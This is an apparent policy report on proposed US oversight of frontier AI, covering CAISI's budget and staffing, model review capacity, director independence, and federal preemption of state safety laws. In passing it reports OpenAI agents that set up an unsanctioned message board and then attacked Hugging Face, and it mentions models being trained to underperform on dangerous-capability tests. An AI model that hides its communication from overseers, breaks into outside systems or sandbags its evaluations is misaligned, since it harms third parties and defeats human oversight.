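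The paper proposes a common scale of AI hazards, based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together and publish them within six months. Each level would have its own safeguards. A model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon might need much stronger protection against theft than one that could only find simple software flaws.

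A scale like this would let the government tighten its requirements gradually instead of having to either approve or ban a model. But agencies may disagree about a model's level, and the paper doesn't specify who would decide if, for example, NIST chose level 2 and an intelligence agency wanted level 4. With a six-month deadline and no final decision-maker, the agencies could easily settle on levels vague enough for all of them to accept.

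The paper's most original proposal is to station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities and would check safeguards during development. The government already does this at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' unsanctioned message board before the agents attacked Hugging Face, while a tester who saw only finished models could not have.

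The paper calls the examiners independent and limits them to national security, but doesn't name the agency that would employ them or explain what they could order a company to do. CAISI's staff have the right technical background, but if they took the job, the same people would be asking engineers for candid help and looking for violations. It would be better for the Office of AI Security to employ the examiners and for CAISI to train them and supply their tests.

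Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to see its problems from the company's point of view. The NRC limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. The period should be much shorter for AI, perhaps 18 months, because an examiner could see several generations of models in that time.

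## Would the authority have enough staff, money and independence?

The stricter proposals would need far more people than CAISI has. Reviewing models before release, licensing auditors and placing examiners inside companies all require experts that AI companies want to hire too. CAISI's head would also need enough independence to report bad news about a powerful company to an administration that might not want to hear it.

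### CAISI and the British institute

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended on September 30. Congress appropriated up to $10 million. The rest, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. CAISI's exact headcount is harder to find because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all the agency's AI work in 2026 without separating CAISI's.

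Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That would put the British institute's budget at nearly $90 million a year. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends more than 40 times as much on its institute as a share of its economy.

The British institute also has closer ties to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. More money would let CAISI do more tests but would not give its leaders that kind of access.

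### How many people would the money pay for?

For fiscal 2027, NIST requested another $16.1 million and 34 new posts for CAISI. Salaries would take only $3.7 million in the first year, partly because NIST expects to fill the posts gradually. Most of the rest would go to benefits, research contracts, services and equipment. The request works out to about $470,000 a post. IFP's separate cost model gives about $450,000 if it includes overhead, contractors and computing.

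At $470,000 a post, the main budget proposals would pay for roughly these numbers of staff:

| Budget | Amount per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | 21 |
| House Appropriations Committee's plan for 2027 | Up to $15 million | 32 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 43 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 57 |
| IFP's fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | 179 |
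| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | 213 |

IFP also priced a limited CAISI at $26 million, close to the president's request. This version could run basic tests of new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. The $84 million version could carry out all of CAISI's tasks in Trump's AI plan. Neither version includes investigators, hearing officers or lawyers to defend rules in court, because the plan doesn't make CAISI a regulator. After covering the $84 million version, Obernolte's $100 million would leave $16 million for these staff, or about 34 posts.

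Even $84 million may be too little for the testing. IFP assumes that CAISI could build most of its tests early and then use them for "many years" before major updates. That seems optimistic, because tests of dangerous abilities will become too easy as models improve, and CAISI will have to keep replacing them. The mathematics test in the GLM-5.2 assessment has already become too easy.

Pay is another obstacle. NIST's request lists AI research scientists at $143,913 or $169,279 a year, far below what leading AI companies pay. The House Science bill would let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000.

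If each of the 15 earned $290,000, and every dollar of salary cost NIST $1.80 in total, as IFP estimates, they would cost

15 × $290,000 × 1.8 = $7.8 million.

That is almost two-fifths of a $20 million budget, so CAISI might not be able to afford many more experts at that salary even without the cap. With $100 million it could, and the cap would then seriously limit how many it could hire.

The cap in the June 16 draft by the U.S. Congress is also badly worded. It limits appointments "under this subsection" to 15, but the subsection also covers the center's ordinary staff, so read literally, the cap could limit all new hiring under the bill. The sponsors clearly meant it to cover only the specially paid experts, and Congress could fix the wording by changing "subsection" to "paragraph".

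### Why did Obernolte withdraw his amendment?

At the House Science Committee's June meeting, Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million. Roll Call reported that he then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but worried that the wrong figure could "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop.

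Transformer's sources instead blamed a rule that stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. They also believed the rule had blocked the larger amendments before anyone formally offered them. Roll Call's account of the meeting contradicts that last detail, but the ceiling could still explain why a proposal with support from both parties never came to a vote.

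Obernolte still wants the larger sum. He argued that the Hugging Face break-in "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", and he has told colleagues that the center probably needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### The 2027 budget

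Authorizing $100 million would not provide the money, because Congress must appropriate it separately. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for CAISI, a little over half the president's request. Part of that must fund grants to develop security features and location checks for AI chips, so CAISI could not spend all of it on testing models. The proposal also sets no minimum, so Commerce could spend less.

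The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills on November 12. Congress had not settled the final figures by early December, and a temporary funding law was due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep programs near the previous year's funding level. The technology loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may have about $10 million, a third less than last year, while companies are releasing models faster.

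CAISI could take money from elsewhere in NIST, as IFP suggests, but the rest of the agency faces proposed cuts. Gates and Szakal (2026) report in *NIST Budget Update* that funding for NIST's laboratories would fall from $844 million to $729 million under the president's request and $725 million under the House plan. The president's request would cut NIST's biotechnology work by 35 percent, though CAISI needs biologists to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

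### Could reviewers keep up with new models?

Google released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026. Suppose a law required a 30-day review of each. The average number of reviews open at once is the rate of new submissions multiplied by the length of a review:

(4 models ÷ 49 days) × 30 days = 2.4.

One developer at this pace would therefore keep two or three reviews open at a time, and four such developers would keep about ten open. The calculation assumes that:

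- every release needs its own review;
- each review takes the full 30 days;
- the companies keep up this pace and space their releases evenly.

The number of staff needed depends on how much work each review takes. Evaluators have to find the setup that brings out a model's full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its output to check whether it solved a problem or found a shortcut. Suppose each review takes eight people working full time, with two each on hacking, biology, loss of control and engineering.

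Exempting minor versions would make a large difference. If only one release in four needed a full review and the others got a five-day check, the load would fall by more than half:

| | Full review of every release | Full review of one release in four |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews open at one developer | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Reviews open at four developers | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| Evaluators needed | 78 | 29 |
| Cost at $470,000 each | $37 million | $14 million |

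The first option would cost more than the president requested for all of CAISI. The second would fit within the House bill's $20 million but leave only $6 million for everything else, including studying Chinese models and developing new tests. CAISI would need some spare staff under either option, because companies don't space their releases evenly.

NIST planned to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, and four without it. These targets understate CAISI's capacity, because it does many evaluations that it doesn't publish. But they are far below the about 119 models a year that four developers would submit at Google's pace.

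The savings depend on a good definition of a minor version. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a review before release, but it requires a new public report after a "substantial modification". The July House text defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. If Congress used the same definition for reviews, a company could train an existing model to be much better at hacking, offer it as before, and argue that it was neither new nor substantially modified.

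It would be safer to use the five-day check to decide which versions get the full 30-day review. Every version would take a short set of tests, and any that scored well above the last fully reviewed version on a dangerous ability would get the full review. The tests would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train models to do badly on them.

### Who could dismiss the head of the office?

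The House Science bill and the FRONTIER Act's July text would both have the commerce secretary choose the head of the office, and neither sets a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal. Trahan's November revisions add Senate confirmation, but a president could still dismiss the head soon afterward.

Congress could allow dismissal only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court has made it very difficult to give this protection to anyone who runs an agency alone. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled that a president must be able to dismiss the bureau's single director at will. It left exceptions for some expert commissions with several members and for lower officials with narrow duties and no power to make policy.

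*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the exception for commissions. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without accusing her of misconduct, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". The Supreme Court had upheld that law in 1935. The justices let her dismissal take effect while they considered the case, which also raised the question of whether judges can reinstate a dismissed official at all. After *Slaughter*, Congress can't count on members of a bipartisan AI commission staying in office against a president's wishes.

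The exception for lower officials may be more useful. A CAISI director who only tested models and reported the results would have narrow duties, so Congress would have a reasonable argument for protecting that director from dismissal. The argument would be much weaker for an official who wrote binding rules or licensed auditors. This is another reason to keep CAISI as a separate laboratory for the regulator. The regulator would answer to the president for policy, while CAISI's director would have some protection. Courts might still reject the arrangement, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

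Congress could also require a president to give it notice and reasons before dismissing the director. The law already requires 30 days' notice and reasons for dismissing inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who sued. A notice rule would make a dismissal like Collin Burns's more embarrassing, but it might not prevent it.

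### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would be easier to protect than the director's job. The House Science bill permits CAISI to publish its evaluations but does not require it to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report on safety incidents, starting in 2028, with the information combined and anonymized. The public would learn about particular models mostly from the companies' own reports, which the companies could redact.

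NIST's 2027 budget request included $5 million for research and publishing evaluations of frontier models, but the administration restricted publication a few months later with the June halt. Senator Ted Budd objected to the halt in a letter to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), rather than to the commerce secretary, who is legally in charge of CAISI.

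Another reason to make publication compulsory is new government-wide guidance on grants, which NIST plans to follow, according to its budget submission. The guidance bars spending federal money to publish research unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. It seems aimed at academic journals' fees, so it may not affect reports on CAISI's own website, but a clear legal duty to publish them would remove any doubt.

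Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within 30 days of a model's release. CAISI could leave out details that would help an attacker, and any official who wanted to withhold more would have to give the reasons to Congress in writing. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would know that a summary was overdue, and Congress could let outsiders sue to have it published.

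A statute can stop only some kinds of pressure. It can forbid a secretary from closing the office, ending tests of American models or suppressing a report without explanation. It can also limit how long other offices may borrow CAISI's staff, which would matter if the White House took the center's senior officials. But no law can prevent a president from choosing a loyal director, or an official from hinting that a harsh finding would hurt next year's budget. Good researchers can also leave if they think nobody will listen to them.

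### Staff from AI companies

CAISI needs people who have built frontier models, and most of them have worked for the companies it tests. Paul Christiano came from OpenAI, as did Jade Leung at the British institute. A ban on hiring from the industry would make CAISI more independent but much less competent.

General ethics law already addresses some conflicts of interest. Federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own finances, including shares they own and jobs they are negotiating. After leaving, they may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled. But they may usually take a job with a company whose model they tested, and the hope of a much higher salary could make a tester less critical.

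A long ban on former testers working for developers would discourage people from joining CAISI, especially when it pays so little. A better compromise would be to let them take those jobs but keep them away from government reviews for two years. CAISI could also have a second team repeat some of each tester's work, which would make it harder for testers to go easy on a future employer.

The House Science bill adds no conflict rules of its own for the director. The June draft would also have the secretary recommend ways to fill gaps in expertise, including fellowships and temporary assignments from "non-governmental entities", which could include AI companies. Congress should forbid developers from paying employees who are on loan to CAISI, and bar those employees from any involvement in tests of their developer's models or its competitors' models.

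The FRONTIER Act is stricter with the private auditors than with the official who would license them. As well as proving their independence to get a license, IVOs would have to:

- disclose where their funding and revenue come from;
- check their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry;
- certify in each report that they have no conflicts of interest;
- hold subcontractors to the same rules.

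The bill lets the Under Secretary decide what counts as independence. If the rules disqualified anyone who had recently worked for an AI company, an IVO might struggle to find qualified staff. If they ignored shares that former employees still held, a tester could lose a lot of money by reporting a serious danger. The rules should focus on current financial ties and allow past employment. Congress should apply the same standard to the Under Secretary, because the provision creating the post sets no such conditions.

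### Fees, donations and access

Fees from developers could give the office a steadier income than yearly appropriations. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The Food and Drug Administration has relied on much larger fees from drug companies since 1992. These fees helped it hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster. But the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years, when Congress renews the fees, and critics argue that this makes it too eager to please the companies that fund it.

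For AI, Congress could set the fee by a fixed formula, such as a share of each developer's spending on computing, and give companies no part in negotiating deadlines. A company would then owe the same amount whatever CAISI concluded about its model. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, which is affordable for companies that spend billions on AI. To protect CAISI from budget disputes, Congress would also have to let it spend the fees without a new appropriation.

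Donations would create a worse conflict of interest than compulsory fees, because a company could stop giving after a bad report. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. The foundation would mainly pay for fellowships and partnerships, not core testing, but it should still refuse money for CAISI from any developer whose models CAISI tests.

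CAISI also depends on developers for access. Only five companies share unreleased models with it, so losing one would leave a large gap, and evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate. A legal right to test would remove most of that pressure, but CAISI would still need each company's engineers to explain how its model works. The law could require developers to provide that help within a fixed time, and CAISI could report any delays alongside its results.

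## What would become of state AI safety laws?

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the safety of frontier models, while Congress has passed none. If Congress gives a federal office power over the same companies, it must decide whether the state laws stay in force. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are called preemption. Disputes over preemption defeated two attempts at federal AI legislation in 2025 and made the 2026 proposals harder to pass.

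### What the three states require

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

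New York's bill originally differed a good deal from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on amendments before she would approve it, and the state adopted them in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended law closely follows California's, as Gluck (2026) shows in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes several differences that remain among the three:

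| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership details on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

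Each state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks that state's law. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the state's incident reports, and New York's Department of Financial Services has an oversight office that can write rules.

These laws are modest. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand a better one. The state laws also count many incidents only if they cause actual harm, such as an injury, so OpenAI might not have been required under them to report the Hugging Face break-in.

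California already lets federal rules replace its own on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow the federal version instead. If Congress adopted a 72-hour deadline, California could decide that it was strict enough and accept it without Congress preempting state law, and companies would have one less report to write.

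### The June draft's three-year ban

The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still apply general laws to AI companies and regulate what happens after a model is deployed. But the draft defines development broadly to include training and fine-tuning a model, choosing its training objectives, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

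Accounts differ on which state laws the draft would displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave the frontier laws alone. That seems wrong, because a framework for testing a model before release is a rule about development.

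Chatbot laws are a harder case. Suppose a state forbids companies to operate companion chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. If the companies can comply only by retraining the model, a developer could argue that the state is regulating development. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state do.

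Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. He expected the dangers of AI to become harder to deny as models improved, and states to respond in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with laws that would have been politically impossible in 2026. The draft would block those laws. Congress has had much more difficulty passing AI laws than states have, so he feared the 2026 rules would stay in place long after they had become inadequate.

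The three-year limit weakens this argument a little, because states could legislate again afterwards unless Congress extended the ban. But three years is a long time in AI. Claude Mythos Preview, which led Trahan to support the draft, was only eight months old in December 2026.

Bullock would accept Congress preempting state laws on transparency, incident reports and audits in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects.

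### The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause

The July bill comes much closer to that exchange. Section 9 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives limits preemption to three subjects:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- audits and other outside assessments of that work;
- reports of safety incidents to governments.

No state could "adopt or enforce" a law on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, decide which systems their own agencies buy, and apply general laws. In a collection of reactions copied by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, welcomed the narrower preemption. ARI still has concerns about the bill, including preemption.

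The bill doesn't define "new", and companies and states could spend years arguing in court about what it means. If "new" obligations are those a state creates after Congress passes the bill, all three existing laws would survive. If they are obligations that go beyond the federal ones, states could enforce matching rules but not stricter ones.

The sponsors apparently want to displace the existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the clause as a ban on passing new laws. Congress could settle the matter by naming the laws it wants to displace.

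Section 9 would also displace some state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Suppose thieves steal the weights of a specialized biology model that a small company trained with 10^24 operations. The company would have no federal duty to report the theft, because the model is far below the 10^26 threshold. But the third subject includes incidents involving any "AI model", so a state apparently could not require the company to report it either.

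The audit requirements have a similar gap. Illinois bases its requirement on revenue, while the federal one would apply only to developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in 36 months. A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over that period could lose its Illinois audit without becoming subject to a federal one. Limiting preemption to companies and models that the federal rules cover would close both gaps.

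Section 9 doesn't mention direct bans on dangerous models. A state might still be able to forbid the release of a model that failed its biological weapons tests, even if it couldn't make the developer publish those tests. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Hochul's amendments removed it. Developers would argue that such a ban interferes with the commerce secretary's power to stop models. Courts can strike down a state law for obstructing a federal one even if Congress has not expressly preempted it, so the outcome is hard to predict.

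### A year without a framework rule

Preemption under section 9 would begin when the bill became law, but many of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027:

1. July 1, 2027. States could no longer enforce their framework, incident and audit rules, if section 9 covers existing laws. The federal duty to publish a report with each new model would begin.
2. December 28, 2027. The Under Secretary's deadline for opening a channel for incident reports would arrive. Until that channel existed, developers would have nowhere to file the reports that the bill requires.
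3. July 1, 2028. Existing large developers would have to publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor.

For a year, then, the companies might have no legal duty to follow a safety framework. One of the reactions that Capitol Releases copied was a worry that state laws could stop applying before their federal replacements were ready. The delay could be longer if the new office missed its deadlines, which is plausible because it would start with no staff.

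Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule takes effect. This would also give developers a reason to want the federal office to start on time, since they would have to follow the state rules until it did.

### OpenAI's plan and the federal floor

OpenAI's June blueprint proposes that Congress adopt the states' main rules as federal law and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Companies would keep most of their present duties but answer to one government. Because the state laws differ, Congress would have to choose among them. The public would lose little protection at first if Congress chose the Illinois audit and the 72-hour deadline, but choosing California's 15-day deadline would weaken the rules in the other two states.

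Trahan's November revisions would instead create a federal floor that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force.

The bill's final text will need to explain how to compare a state rule with a federal one. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, but only if someone has been hurt, while the federal rule allows 72 hours and also covers near misses. The state rule has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. The simplest answer is to apply both, so that a company would report an injury within 24 hours and a near miss within 72.

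To see how the four designs differ, suppose Congress passes one of the federal proposals in 2027. In 2028, a developer loses control of a model, and New York responds by cutting its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24.

| Federal design | New York's present 72-hour rule | Its stricter 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Probably suspended for three years, with a federal deadline of 15 days | Probably blocked until the ban ends |
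| FRONTIER Act, July text | Depends on the meaning of "new" (the federal deadline is also 72 hours) | Displaced, with no end date |
| OpenAI's plan | Replaced by whatever deadline Congress chose | Displaced |
| Federal floor | Survives unless the federal deadline is shorter | Survives |

The June draft would probably preempt New York's rule, but it lets states regulate "post-deployment activities". Because a developer can lose control of a model after deployment, New York could argue that its rule still applies to those incidents.

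Under a federal floor, the strictest state might in practice set the deadline for the whole country. A developer that had already reported an incident to New York would gain little by waiting two more days to report it to the federal government. Supporters of strong rules would welcome this, but a company might reasonably object to New York's legislature deciding for the other 49 states.

### What state attorneys general could do

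The FRONTIER Act would partly make up for preemption by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. An attorney general who opted in would receive developers' incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use. The attorney general could also sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance. Licensed auditors could refer violations directly to these attorneys general.

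This is a real power because a state could act when the Justice Department did not. States without their own AI laws could also take part. But the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give the federal government a lot of control over how states use this power.

States would opt in under regulations from the Under Secretary, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. An Under Secretary who disliked state enforcement could choose not to write any, and developers would then argue that no state could opt in. Congress could prevent this by letting state attorneys general opt in by letter if the regulations were late.

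The bill is also unclear about how much of an auditor's report the states would see. One provision lets attorneys general receive the reports, while another has developers send them redacted copies. An attorney general who thought a developer had redacted too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

The most important limit is on state lawsuits. A state attorney general would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general before suing, and the federal government could join the case. If the federal government sued first over the same violation, the state could not file its own suit while that case continued. If the state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold.

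Suppose a developer hides the theft of a model's weights for 30 days, and the attorney general of Illinois learns of it from an employee. Illinois sues for the maximum:

30 × $1 million = $30 million.

The Justice Department then sues over the same violation, and the Illinois case stops. A month later the department settles for $500,000. Illinois could resume its case only if the federal suit ended "without a binding resolution on the merits", so a settlement that bound both sides would probably end the state's case too.

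An administration could use this rule to protect a company it favored. The rule rightly keeps a developer from paying several governments for one mistake, but Congress could achieve that by subtracting any federal penalty from what a state can collect. In this example, Illinois could then continue its case and seek the other $29.5 million.

### The case for one set of rules

A company can't easily train a separate version of a frontier model for one state, so a strict law in one large state can affect customers everywhere, including in states whose voters would have chosen differently. Frazier, who testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in 2025, warned that "parochial, unneighborly" state laws could stall AI development.

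Duplication could also become expensive. If all 50 states required separate audits at $2 million each, a developer would pay $100 million a year, or 3 percent of the average yearly AI spending of a company that barely reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Giving 50 sets of auditors access to a company's systems would also make its models much easier to steal.

Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, based on expertise. Illinois requires competent auditors who follow accepted practices, but its law gives no agency clear power to set detailed standards for them. He expects these auditors, whom developers choose and pay, to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department has decades of experience with complicated rules and could write such standards.

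Bullock adds that this expertise takes years to build. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to handle most of the response, and it will do so badly if it starts building expertise only after a disaster. This is a strong argument for a federal office, but Congress wouldn't need to displace state laws to create one. The office could build its expertise while the states continued to enforce their own rules.

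### The case for leaving states free to act

The federal proposals draw heavily on state laws. Parts of the June draft copy California's law almost word for word, and Illinois required independent audits before the FRONTIER Act was introduced in Congress. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If an idea fails in one state, the others can avoid it, whereas a mistake in a federal law affects the whole country and may take Congress years to correct.

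States can also act as a backup when the federal government does little. The administration has withheld CAISI's assessments of American models since June 2026, but California's law still requires developers to publish their own reports. California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A suit under general law could still go ahead if the FRONTIER Act were in force, but the state could lose the reporting rules that help it identify future cases.

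The greatest danger is that Congress replaces working state laws with an ineffective federal office. The office might lack money, or its head might refuse to license auditors. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". If the federal office then did nothing, companies would face no minimum safety requirements, and states could not impose their own.

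So far, the states have not created much of a patchwork for frontier developers. Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. A company can satisfy both the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. A patchwork could still develop as more states act, and Michigan and Massachusetts have their own bills. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus among the state proposals, centered on publishing and carrying out safety frameworks.

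A federal floor therefore seems the better choice for now. It would add federal expertise without making the public depend entirely on one new office. Congress could reduce duplication by requiring states to accept federal reports and audits that meet state standards, much as California's law already allows for incidents. If states later adopted conflicting rules, Congress could preempt them then, when it would understand the problem much better.

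### Why Congress has not agreed

In 2025 Republicans made the first big attempt to preempt state AI laws, offering states almost nothing in return. They put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into the president's budget bill, and supporters later offered to shorten it to five years. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. The vote showed that even many senators who wanted fewer AI rules would not ban state laws without a federal replacement.

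Trump tried again in November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". He wanted Congress to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but several Republicans objected, as Reason (2025) reported. Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy saw it as federal overreach. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley also opposed it, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

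Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a light national framework for AI. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. But a president can't cancel a state law by order. The task force has to convince a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, which is difficult when Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI.

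Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption will need votes from both parties, as Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed to the June draft. Other Democrats were less willing, and the House Democrats' AI commission complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

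Separate talks in the Senate involved Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; John Thune, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The talks seemed close to a result in early September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 16 the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

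The strictness of federal rules and the fate of state laws are hard to negotiate separately. A Democrat might give up state laws in exchange for licensed auditors and emergency orders, but probably not in exchange for the proof of reasonable precautions that the senators were discussing. Republicans who accept strict federal rules will usually want preemption of state laws in return. Roll Call reported in September that Trump still opposed regulation.

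The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the House in September, and neither chamber had passed a frontier safety bill by early December. Trahan published her revisions in November under her own name. Obernolte has long supported preemption, so he may find a federal floor hard to accept.

After these bills expire in January 2027, Democrats will decide which new ones reach a vote, and that should help Trahan's version. But Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences among state laws to outlast the midterms, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

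Delay will probably strengthen the Democrats' position. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and other states can pass stricter laws while Congress debates. Developers that want a single set of rules therefore have more reason to compromise than Democrats who are satisfied with the state laws. One possible deal would preempt state rules only on the FRONTIER Act's three subjects, only once the federal rules were in effect, and only for a few years.

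## How would it share the work with other federal agencies?

CAISI can measure what a model can do, but other federal agencies have most of the classified information, legal powers and emergency staff that the government would need if tests showed that a model was dangerous. Congress would have to decide who tests for each danger, who learns the results and who must act on them.

| Task | Who does it now | What that agency adds |
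|---|---|---|
| Classified hacking tests and threat intelligence | The NSA and other intelligence agencies | Knowledge of how foreign hackers actually work |
| Nuclear and biological expertise | The Energy Department's laboratories, with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for biology | Scientists who can judge whether a dangerous answer is correct |
| Cyber incidents | CISA | Power to make civilian federal agencies fix flaws, and help for hospitals and utilities |
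| Export controls | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Power to require a license |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Lawsuits over false safety claims |
| Lawsuits and prosecutions | The Justice Department | Power to take developers and hackers to court |

The FTC could sue a developer that advertised safeguards it had switched off. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offense, and its work centers on consumers, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. The FRONTIER Act's July text gives the FTC no role, but it does ban knowingly false statements in developers' reports on new models. The FTC and the Justice Department could therefore both pursue the same false report, and the bill doesn't specify which would go first.

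### How agencies test models together

CAISI already borrows expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from outside the Commerce Department:

- the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
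- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- NIH.

Members contribute specialists and equipment, and work together to develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. They can also join CAISI's tests of unreleased models under its agreements with developers.

This is a sensible way to divide the work. CAISI's staff know how to draw out a model's full abilities, for example, but it may take a weapons scientist with a security clearance to judge whether an answer about a nuclear device would work.

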